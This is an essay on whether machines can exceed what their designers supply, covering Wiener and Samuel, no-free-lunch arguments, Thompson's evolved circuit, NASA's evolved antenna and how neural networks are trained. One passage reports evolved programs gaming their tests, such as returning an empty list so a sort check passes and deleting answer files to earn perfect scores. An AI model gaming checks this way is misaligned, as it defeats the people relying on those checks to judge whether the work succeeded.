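Ashby had built a small machine that worked this way, the homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles were not all stable in the middle, the machine used a table of random numbers to change the settings inside the boxes until it found a combination that kept them there. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations without knowing which would work.

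Ashby hoped that a larger machine could find a form of social organisation that met targets such as fewer than 100,000 people unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. This is much less convincing, because the homeostat could test a setting by trying it, but nobody can try thousands of economies. The machine would need a model of one. He recommended searching in models because it is faster, but whoever builds the model must understand the economy fairly well, or the machine will find an answer that works only in the model.

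### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Game-playing programs already existed when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He thought the belief dangerous because it led people to assume they would always be in control.

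Wiener's main example was a program developed at IBM to play checkers (draughts). Programs of this kind rate a position by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with its own weight. The programmer chooses the factors, and the program sets the weights by reviewing its past games and finding the values that best fit the ones it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such programs were clearly better than their programmers. He granted that their list of factors was rigid, but saw originality in their tactics and even in the details of their strategy. They were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because most of them had been programmed to use the same strategy for the whole game.

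Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the elements of any machine they make, but he worried that they would understand too late. A machine works faster than its operators, and automatic programming hides from them many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted. People therefore had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted.

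Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In the extract on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he said that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or smaller ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

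Samuel accepted that his program could beat him. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. His program later won a game against the Connecticut state champion, whom the biographical profile *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes as the fourth-ranked player in the nation. According to the analysis in *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the game was a draw until the champion blundered, and he then failed to punish a blunder by the program. These errors make the win less impressive, but the program could be better than Samuel without being a master.

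Samuel and Wiener largely agreed that the machine's goal came from people. Samuel thought this refuted Wiener, but Wiener's warning depends on it, since the war machine does its damage by pursuing the goal that people gave it. They disagreed about whether people who supply the goal also control the results. Samuel's principle doesn't show that they do, because a smaller intention can follow from the programmer's rules and still be one that the programmer never foresaw and would have rejected.

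Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Many of his opponents would accept the second option, which is close to Chalmers's premise that the brain is a machine. If a mechanism could produce only what a designer put into it, it would be hard to explain how unguided evolution produced the brain.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been complacent about computers, partly because he thought they would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Samuel still called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified, but he thought Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible in 1952. So although Samuel coined the slogan that nothing comes out which has not been put in, he did not think it set a low limit on what machines could do.

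### The no free lunch theorem

More recent versions of the argument appeal to a theorem. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that if a search does better than average on one class of problems, it must do worse on the rest. Averaged over all possible problems, every search does equally well, including blind guessing.

The theorem applies to a finite set of candidates, each of which has a score. A problem, written *f*, is one complete assignment of scores to candidates. A search, written *a*, tests *m* different candidates one after another, and may use the scores so far to choose the next. Call the resulting list of scores *d*. For any two searches *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and any list *d*,

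Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>)

P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) is the probability that search *a* gets the scores *d* when it tests *m* candidates on problem *f*. Σ<sub>*f*</sub> adds these probabilities over every possible problem. Any two searches have the same total for each list of scores, so averaged over all problems they do equally well on any measure of success that depends only on the scores.

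For example, suppose three candidates each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems, from 000 to 111. Each search may test two candidates and succeeds if it finds a 1. One search tests the first candidate and then the second, and the other tests the third and then the second.

| Problems | Successes, testing first then second | Successes, testing third then second |
|---|---|---|
| Scores never fall from left to right (000, 001, 011, 111) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
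| The other four (010, 100, 101, 110) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All eight | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Someone who knows that scores never fall from left to right should start on the right, but without any such knowledge there is no reason to prefer either search. A search that used the result of its first test to choose its second would also succeed on six of the eight problems. When all eight count equally, an untested candidate is equally likely to score 0 or 1, whatever the search has already found.

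In 2020 researchers at Google described a program that evolved machine-learning methods from basic mathematical operations. Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) quotes the programmer and philosopher Jonathan Bartlett, who uses the theorem to argue against hopes that this approach can be extended to much more complex AI. Bartlett compares a universally good search to a perpetual motion machine, and is not surprised that the researchers found some problems their method could solve.

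He is right that no search method works well on every problem, but nobody needs one that does. The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and almost all of them have no pattern. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so if each string scores 0 or 1, there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible problems. Fewer than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> computer programs are shorter than a million bits, so such programs can describe fewer than one in 2<sup>48,576</sup> of those problems. A problem whose fitness function fits on a page is therefore very unusual. The theorem also applies to human engineers, who would do no better than a blind search when averaged over all possible problems, so it cannot show that engineers can find things that machines cannot.

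Four decades earlier, Ashby had explained why real problems are easier than the worst case. Suppose a solution consists of 1,000 settings with 100 options each. Testing every combination would take 100<sup>1000</sup> trials. If the searcher can get each setting right separately, 100,000 trials are enough, or little more than a day at one trial a second. Most real problems fall between these extremes. He also thought that small changes usually have small effects in nature, so a searcher can test a few designs and move in the direction that improves them. His example was aircraft design, which is fairly straightforward except near critical points such as the speed of sound, where the air's behaviour changes abruptly.

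The theorem also requires each candidate's score to be fixed. In 2005 Wolpert and Macready showed that when players train by competing among themselves to produce a champion, some methods do better than others, even averaged over all problems.

None of this guarantees that a particular problem has a structure that a particular search can use. Eric Holloway, a colleague of Bartlett's in this debate, gives the example of a word game in which a player changes one letter at a time and every step must be an English word. CAT can become DOG through COT and COG, but Mind Matters reports no such route from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION. Software may be similar, since changing one character usually breaks a program. Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* quotes Yampolskiy's suggestion that small improvements may not form a continuous path to the programs people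 want. This is a serious objection to evolving software by small random changes, but it depends on the structure of the problem, not on whether the programmer knows the answer.

Practical researchers can still learn from the theorem. In *No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian suspect that many papers would never be published if researchers had to explain how their methods got round it. To do so, they would have to name the structure in the problem that the method exploits.

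### Active information

William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading proponent of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks tried to measure what a programmer contributes. In 2009 they compared two searches for the same target. If *p* is the probability that a blind search succeeds, and *q* the probability that an assisted search does, they defined the active information of the assisted search as

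log<sub>2</sub>(*q*/*p*)

Suppose the target is a string of 20 ones, and each search may test 1,024 strings. There are 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits, so a blind search that never repeats itself has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. The assisted search receives a score for each string it tests, equal to the number of ones. It starts from any string, flips each bit in turn, and keeps each change that raises the score. It finds the target in at most 21 tests, so its chance of success, *q*, is 1. The active information is log<sub>2</sub>(1,024), or 10 bits. If the assisted search succeeded only half the time, the active information would be 9 bits.

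Dembski and Marks conclude that the assisted search succeeds because the programmer has supplied those bits. They also address the possibility of finding the assisted search by chance. In a collection of searches whose average success rate is *p*, at most a fraction *p*/*q* can succeed with probability *q* or better, because otherwise the average would be higher. In the example, no more than 1 in 1,024 searches could be certain to succeed. Picking a good search blindly and then running it is therefore no more likely to reach the target than blind search.

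The arithmetic is correct, and so is the conclusion in this example, because whoever wrote the score knew that the answer was all ones. But the conclusion does not follow in general. Suppose a stranger secretly chooses the string and says only how many bits of each guess match it. The same search still finds the string in 21 tests, and the active information is still 10 bits, but the programmer has no idea what the string is. After the first test, each answer shows whether one bit was right or wrong, and 20 such answers are exactly enough to identify one string among 1,048,576. The programmer's rule would have found any of the others equally well.

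So active information measures how much better one search does than another, and does not identify who or what supplied the facts about the answer. Dembski and Marks could reply that the stranger is intelligent too. But the answers could come from measurements. When an engineer tests a wing in a wind tunnel, the air determines the result, and nobody has to know in advance which wing is best. Someone may still ask why nature has enough order for such tests to be useful, but a programmer can use that order without explaining it or having put it there.

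The programmer does make an important contribution by finding a score that gives partial credit and a search rule that can use it. If the stranger said only "right" or "wrong", changing one bit at a time would be no better than guessing. Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem* similarly concludes that engineers should use as much knowledge of their problem as they can. It also reports that Wolpert thought Dembski had misapplied the theorem in an earlier book against evolution, and that he described Dembski's treatment of it as "written in jello".

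### What a designer fixes

The claim that a machine can do only what its designer put in may refer to any of four things: the goal, the range of solutions the machine can express, the rule by which it searches, or the solution itself. In Mitchell's example, a robot has to cross a room in at most 100 moves. The programmer sets the goal by measuring the distance to the exit, limits the possible solutions to strings of 200 bits, and uses selection, crossover and mutation as the search rule, but does not specify the route.

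Fixing the space excludes some solutions. The robot can never find a route of 101 moves. But a designer can choose a very large space without knowing what is in it, such as all the programs in a general-purpose programming language. The space can even be larger than the designer realises. When Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip, it used physical properties that he had not planned for.

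| Argument | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace: people must know the operations | The search rule | Answers that nobody has worked out |
| Ashby's critic: a machine selects only what its designer made it select | The goal | Which candidate meets the goal |
| Samuel: a machine's intentions come from its programmer | The goal, and the rules for deriving smaller goals | Moves that the programmer did not foresee |
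| Wolpert and Macready: no search is best on every problem | The search rule | Rules that suit the problems people actually have |
| Dembski and Marks: success above chance needs information | The search rule and the goal, which must suit each other | Solutions that tests reveal and the programmer does not know |
| Holloway: small steps may not connect the words | The space, and any search rule that takes small steps | Better-connected spaces, and rules that take larger steps |
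| Turing's dishonest teacher | The solution itself | Nothing |

Only the last row describes a machine fully limited by its designer, and Turing meant it as an example of cheating. The brain-first view would require every machine to have a similar limit, because a designer who has to know the solution to general intelligence has to know how intelligence works.

Holloway also appeals to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He tells Mind Matters that evolved programs tend to be "quick hacks" for this reason, and that humans are the only known source of fundamental insights. This is a fair warning about goals, because a search will exploit any gap between the score and what its designer wanted, but it does not show that every possible score has such a gap. He also argues for keeping people involved, citing an experiment by Brian Woolley and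 Kenneth Stanley in which a search with human guidance found solutions faster and in simpler forms than fully automatic searches did. That is good evidence that human insight helps, but the automatic searches also found solutions.

He also argues that he and Marks have proved that algorithms cannot generate endless novelty. The title of their paper, *Observation of Unbounded Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms is Unknowable*, suggests a weaker result, that nobody could confirm the novelty was endless. Either way, a singularity would need only enough novelty to get well past the human level, and neither result would rule that out.

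A designer can also leave more of these choices to the machine. The checkers programs adjusted their own weights, and Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to how many further levels of decision engineers could hand over. A program could choose its own factors or try different search rules if it had a way to compare the results. Someone would still have to set the top-level goal, but in checkers that goal is to win games, and a person can specify it without knowing any strategy. The equivalent for general intelligence would be a set of tests that only an intelligent machine could pass. Writing those tests requires knowing what intelligent behaviour looks like, which people can study without knowing how the brain produces it.

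## What genetic algorithms have found that their programmers did not design

Evolutionary search has produced many things that no programmer put in. People who cite these results often treat three claims as one: that nobody foresaw the result, that it was better than human work, and that nobody can explain it. One can be true without the others. For example, a program that exploits a flaw in its test may surprise everyone but be useless and easy to explain.

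### Thompson's circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known example, from 1996, in which Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip at the University of Sussex. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of 64 by 64 cells that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. Each cell performs a simple logical operation, such as AND, on signals from its four neighbours, and can also pass their signals on. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Eighteen bits set what each cell did and how it was connected, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

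The circuit had to distinguish square-wave tones of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by settling at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, or with components slow enough to time the signal, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible, and Taubes (1998), in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, compares it to telling a year from a decade with only the second hand of a watch, and without counting.

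Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the output. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and produced the other 49 by crossover and mutation, flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best scored above zero only because of noise. The best circuit then improved in stages.

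| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady high | Steady high |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady high | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Steady low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 4,100 | Steady low | Steady high |

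Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. The experiment took two to three weeks, while he worked on another project. He wrote that some of the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The chip's cells are amplifiers, which designers use so that they are nearly always fully on or fully off. Thompson's experiment did not require this, and the evolved circuits also used the states in between.

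The computer ran about 250,000 trials, in 5,000 generations of 50. There are 2<sup>1800</sup> possible strings, a number with 542 digits. Nobody knows how many of those strings would have worked, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how hard the search was. Only 32 of the 100 cells turned out to matter, so a vast number of strings describe effectively the same circuit. But even 32 cells need 576 bits, which allow about 10<sup>173</sup> combinations, so it is very unlikely that Thompson got his circuit by trying designs at random.

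In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands explain how a search can make progress in such a large space. Many mutations have no effect on the score, so a population can drift from design to design until a mutation raises it. In their simplest example, a two-bit design scores 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing 00 to 01 does not raise the score, but it leaves the design one flip away from 11 instead of two. In a long string, harmless changes like this can connect designs that differ in many bits. Holloway's worry that small steps may not lead to the answer therefore applies less to circuits like Thompson's than to software.

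Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced all the wiring that led to the output and found that about half the cells and wires had no path to it. He also wrote a program that held cells constant one after another and kept each change that did no harm. The 32 cells that remained included some with no path to the output, yet holding one of these constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, which chip designers normally try to prevent.

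Thompson's later tests explained only part of the circuit's behavior. The unconnected cells lie along the routes of signals whose timing is critical, and they seem to fine-tune the delays. He could also explain how most of the circuit turns a small difference in timing into a steady output. But he could not explain how the circuit registers the length of each input pulse, when every part he could measure was inactive during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this behavior. One guess is that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gains or loses charge during the pulse.

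The circuit is sensitive to temperature because its only measure of time is the physical behaviour of its parts. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C to which the chip had been exposed during the experiment. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for a small fraction of the time during one of the tones.

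Thompson also moved the final population to a different part of the same chip. The previously best string scored about 7% lower there, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Taubes reported that Thompson's circuits stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees, but that exaggerates how fragile this circuit was.

Thompson said that a human design would have needed either a clock or 10 to 100 times as many logic elements as the evolved circuit. In his paper, he claimed only that the circuit used significantly less of the chip than a human design would, and admitted that "genius designers" might prove him wrong. The claim is plausible, but he did not test it by giving human designers the same problem.

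### What Thompson had to supply

Thompson did not know what the circuit would look like or how it would measure time. But he chose the task, the chip, the corner of the chip to use, and the positions of the input and output. He also designed the score, which took the most work. He set the mutation rate using a colleague's theory and his own experiments, and he reset the chip before each trial so that no circuit could benefit from what the previous one had left behind.

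Thompson's earlier experiments failed because their scoring rule considered only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a 0, which gave no credit for slight progress. At generation 220 of the successful run, for example, the best circuit mostly copied its input, but its high voltage was slightly lower than normal. The old rule would probably have missed that difference. Thompson replaced it with a circuit that added up the output voltage over each half-second burst, so even a small change in the average counted.

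The new score was proportional to

|*k*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>*S*<sub>10</sub>|

*S*<sub>1</sub> is the total of the readings for the five 1 kHz bursts, and *S*<sub>10</sub> is the total for the five 10 kHz bursts. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could use a high output for either tone. Thompson deliberately allowed both options, reasoning that a problem with more solutions is easier to solve. The best circuits switched which tone produced the high output between generations 1,400 and 2,800.

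The constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> blocked a useless shortcut. A circuit that connects the input directly to the output is high half the time during either tone, so its output does not distinguish them. But small quirks in the measuring equipment produced slightly different readings for the two tones. When both constants were 1, this difference raised the scores of such circuits slightly, and the search got stuck on them. So Thompson set *k*<sub>1</sub> to 1/30,730.746 and *k*<sub>2</sub> to 1/30,527.973, values he found by experiment. They differ by less than 1%, but this was enough to give the shortcut a score of zero.

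Thompson needed to know a lot about electronics and how searches fail, and he learned some of it from failed experiments. He could recover from them because a full run took only a few weeks and he could watch the output on an oscilloscope. Someone trying to evolve general intelligence would find it much harder to notice that a population had settled on a useless shortcut, and much more expensive to start again.

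### An antenna for three satellites

An evolved antenna has flown in space on Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three satellites, each about half a metre across. Derek Linden, an antenna engineer (not the neuroscientist David Linden), worked on it with computer scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

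Linden, Hornby and colleagues encoded each antenna as a set of instructions for building it from wire, such as adding a piece of a given length or turning by a given angle. A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform. The score combined signal strength in the required directions with the amount of power the antenna would reflect back instead of transmitting. SpaceNews reports that the initial design took about 10 hours of computing.

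The first antenna had four identical arms. While it was being tested for flight, NASA changed the satellites' orbit, so the antenna also had to transmit straight up, not just sideways. Four symmetrical arms send no signal straight up, so the engineers changed the encoding to allow only one arm. They also ruled out branches, which were hard to make accurately, and changed how the algorithm scored designs. In less than a month they had a new antenna, which NASA launched on 22 March 2006.

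NASA had also hired a contractor to design an antenna by conventional methods. Each satellite carried two antennas, so the engineers compared pairs on a model of the satellite. A pair of the contractor's antennas was 38% efficient, a mixed pair was 80% efficient, and a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, compared with about five for the contractor's.

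In a 2004 award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that the contractor's antenna had failed to meet the mission's requirements and that theirs had met them. The summary of their paper in the same entry calls the two comparable in performance. Both could be true if the contractor's antenna narrowly missed the requirements. Either way, the comparison is with one contractor's design, not the best any engineer could do.

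*Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) says that expert designers would be unlikely to produce the evolved antenna's shape. MIT Technology Review's *Unnatural Selection* (2005) emphasizes that Jason Lohn, a computer scientist on the team, had not taken a course on electromagnetism since he was an undergraduate. But the team relied on experience with wire antennas to choose what kind to evolve, and they needed to know why four symmetrical arms would not suit the new orbit.

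Lohn told the magazine that evolved designs are frequently "completely unintelligible". This is less true of the antenna than of Thompson's circuit. Engineers may be unable to say why each bend is where it is, but they understand the physics of how the antenna works and can simulate it. Nobody has managed to simulate how Thompson's circuit measures time.

### Koza's reinvented and new inventions

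John Koza, a researcher at Stanford University, developed genetic programming, in which the candidates are computer programs. These programs can build something else, such as a circuit. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that he considers competitive with human work. Each had to meet at least one of eight criteria, which include matching or improving on a patented invention, being publishable as a new scientific result, and holding its own in a competition against people or programs they wrote. Some criteria are much easier to meet than others, and one listed result is a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs.

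Of the 31 results that involve patents, 29 either fell under an earlier patent or did the same job as a patented invention in a different way. In one run, the task was to design a filter that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first generation used a single capacitor. By the end, the best circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor, and it infringed George Campbell's 1917 patent. Koza's team had supplied the types of component and the ways of connecting them, but had not designed the ladder.

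Reinventing Campbell's filter showed that a search could start from almost nothing and reach a design that had once earned a patent, though the design was already known. Koza's team also had an advantage over Campbell, because they knew that the problem had a solution and that ordinary components were enough to build it.

The two remaining results are stronger evidence because they were new inventions. Both concern controllers, which use feedback to keep something such as a temperature or a speed at a chosen value. One is a set of rules for adjusting a common type of controller, and the other is a group of controllers of a different type. Koza reports that they outperform the standard methods. The patents name Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter as the inventors, and according to MIT Technology Review, Koza would not credit the program. Engineers can also read the designs, because Koza's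 team encoded controllers in terms of the parts engineers normally use. Koza points out that this makes the results easier to understand and trust.

### An empty list, elbows and spinning robots

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 stories of unexpected results, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted. They call it a "greatest hits" collection, so it shows what can happen but not how often. They also treat surprise as depending on the experimenter, and warn that many of the results look obvious in hindsight.

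GenProg is a program that uses evolutionary search to repair faulty software. In one reported case, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program and tested whether the numbers in each candidate repair's output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, researchers scored candidates on how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave it and others perfect scores. When researchers limited how much processor time candidates could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. They eventually got working repairs by improving the scoring or forbidding such behaviour. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is a gap between what researchers meant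 to select for and what they selected for.

Researchers can also be wrong about what is impossible. Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage, so they used a simulator to build up a large stock of gaits. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the search found one in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

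In the third case, evolved robot controllers did better than a well-known human design. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the controllers for real robots with two wheels and two light sensors. A classic way to make such a robot drive towards a light is to connect each sensor to the opposite wheel, and Watson and Ficici wanted to see whether a search would find this design. Some of their robots backed towards the light instead, and others reached it by spinning in loops.

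Spinning, which looks wasteful, still worked at high motor speeds, when the classic design could not correct its course quickly enough. It was also less affected by small differences between robots, and spinning robots were less likely to get stuck in corners. Watson and Ficici explained that the search found spinning because a very large share of the possible settings produce it, while only a tiny share produce the classic design, which requires a delicate balance.

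| Result | Unforeseen? | Better than human work? | Unexplained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Yes | Probably smaller than a human design, but untested | Partly: how it measures time |
| ST5 antenna | Yes, its shape | Better than one contractor's | No, though the reasons for its exact shape are unclear |
| Campbell's filter | No, Campbell had patented it | Equal | No |
| New controllers | Yes | Better than standard methods | No |
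| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| Walking on elbows | Yes | No comparison | No |
| Spinning robots | Yes | Better at high speed and in corners | No |

In most of these cases, people understood the result once they had studied it. Thompson's circuit is the exception, and it shows that a search can produce a working device before anyone knows how it works. Proponents of the brain-first view hold that this cannot happen with intelligence. These cases make that claim harder to accept as a general principle, but intelligence may differ from telling two tones apart in ways that matter.

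### The difficulty of evolving software

Yampolskiy argued in 2018 that none of this amounted to evolving software. He wrote that nobody had evolved a non-trivial program from scratch without human help, counting a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. He also quoted a review which found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops (one loop inside another), which a beginner can write.

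His most striking example is AI Programmer, a system whose developers, Becker and Gottschlich, said it had generated "numerous complete software programs". It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and that program included a string of random characters with mismatched brackets. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations.

Yampolskiy suggested that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a better title for their paper. That is slightly unfair, because the search made use of partial success. The longer message has 15 more characters and took about a thousand times as many generations. With blind guessing among 26 letters and a space, it would have been about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> times as hard to find. But the system's developers already knew the message, and any programmer could have written the program in a minute, so the search did not find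 anything worth knowing.

Yampolskiy also dismissed the human-competitive results as "just optimizations". This undersells the circuits and antennas, because the search determined how many parts to use and how to connect them, as well as their sizes. His point about computing power is stronger, since much of the field's progress came from longer runs on larger machines. Koza's two new inventions came from a run that lasted 28.8 days, more than eight times his group's average.

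Yampolskiy blamed the lack of a smooth path between working programs for how little random changes to code had achieved by 2018. This is a good explanation of those results, but weaker evidence about what evolutionary search can ever do, as he partly recognised. He noted that researchers first described artificial neurons in 1943, and that until 2010 people could reasonably have asked why artificial neural networks performed so much worse than natural ones. Artificial networks later improved greatly, mainly because of more data and computing power, along with better software and some new ideas. His survey also came before researchers used language models in evolutionary search, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, where a model generates the changes to the code.

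### Narrow tasks

The circuit, the antenna and the new controllers show that a machine can find things its designer did not already know. People supplied the goal, the range of possible designs and the search rule, but not the solution. But each task was narrow, and a computer could quickly measure whether one candidate was better than another. Success at one such task also did little to make the next one easier. After evolving a circuit that could tell two tones apart, Thompson evolved one that could distinguish the spoken words "stop" and "go", which is still far from understanding speech.

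Some researchers have tried to rely less on goals set by people. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. When they selected the robots that ended up closest to the exit, 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that got out, compared with 39 of 40 when they ignored the exit and selected robots for behaving differently from the others. Selecting for closeness had kept leading robots into dead ends near the exit. A designer's idea of progress can therefore hinder the search, but Stanley and Lehman still had to decide what counted as different behaviour.

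In 2019 they and two colleagues went further with POET, a program that evolves the problems as well as the solutions. The problems were obstacle courses, and the solutions were simulated two-legged robots that had to cross them. One robot learned to cross flat ground while dragging its knee. The program then moved it to a course with short stumps, where it learned to walk upright. When the program returned it to the flat course, it was much faster. No one had planned that sequence, though people had decided that every problem would be an obstacle course and every solution a way of walking.

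## How much today's AI owes to brain science

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks. Developers train them by gradient descent, repeatedly changing the network's numbers in the direction that reduces its error. These systems were not produced by a genetic algorithm or copied from a brain. Allen and Greaves expected software of this kind to require a prior scientific understanding of human cognition. The way AI actually developed is the best available test of that view, and the result depends on how much of the method came from neuroscience.

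### Following a slope

A language model is in effect a very long formula. It takes in text, written as numbers, and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text that people have written and checks what probability *p* it gave to the token that came next. The error is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks.

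Gradient descent then changes every weight *w* by the rule

new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

The slope is the rate at which the error rises as *w* increases, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has only one weight and must choose between "mat" and "moon" after "the cat sat on the". It gives "mat" a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>), which makes the slope *p* − 1. If *w* starts at 0 and η is 1, training goes as follows.

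| Step | *w* | Probability of "mat" | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.35 | −0.29 |

In a real model, most weights affect the error only indirectly, through many later operations. Backpropagation finds their slopes with the chain rule of calculus. It works backwards from the error, computing how much the error depends on the last operation, how much that operation depends on the one before, and so on to the beginning. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight and takes about twice as much computing as making the prediction.

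A genetic algorithm would treat the weights as a string, make random variants, test each one and breed from the best. Each test takes a full run of the model but returns a single score, with no sign of which weights caused the error. In a network with a million weights, a small step in a random direction changes the error, on average, by about 1/1,250 as much as an equally long step straight down the slope. The best of a million random variants would reduce the error by only about half a percent as much as that downhill step. Backpropagation finds the slope with about as much computation as three runs of the model. Thompson could not have used it for his circuit, because a switch on a chip is either on or off and therefore has no slope to follow.

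Evolution strategies, which descend from Rechenberg's work in the 1960s, fall between the two methods. The program still tests random variants, but it averages all their changes, giving more weight to those that scored well. With a million variants of a million-weight network and no noise in the scores, the averaged step would be about 71% as effective as one straight down the slope. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that in very large networks, if the changes are small enough, this average approaches the slope that backpropagation calculates directly. Random testing can therefore replace calculus, but it takes many more runs.

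They also trained a small language model with populations of up to 1,048,576 variants, and compared it with a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per step. The evolved model ended with a slightly lower error, 3.40 bits per byte of text against 3.58, but training it took about 180 times as much chip time. The two networks also had different designs, which may explain some of the difference in error.

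Random variants do better when a model has already learned a great deal and only needs adjusting. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to adjust every weight of billion-weight language models this way, which most researchers had thought impractical. Sarkar's team then used their own version to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on a number puzzle. The model reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for a standard slope-based method given the same time and hardware. Evolution strategies also work where no slope is available. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes using them to train models on how well their answers match what they report knowing, because ordinary backpropagation cannot connect two separate runs of a model.

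In both gradient descent and genetic algorithms, people write the procedure and the scoring rule, and the computer finds the solution. Programmers don't have to know the facts a model learns or which of its several billion numbers should store them.

### What came from neuroscience

The artificial neuron comes from brain science. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as logic devices that are either on or off, and showed that networks of them could perform simple calculations. The psychologist Donald Hebb added in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use. Frank Rosenblatt combined these ideas in the perceptron of 1958, a machine that learned by adjusting the weights of its connections. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts this history and quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb, who calls the McCulloch–Pitts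 account "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems.

Cobb's example is a neuron that signals when a maggot's body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the further the body stretches, so it signals the amount of stretch as well as a yes or no. An artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Engineers used a rough model of the brain that turned out to be badly wrong but was still useful. This is much stronger evidence that brain science helped AI than that AI had to wait for brain science to be right.

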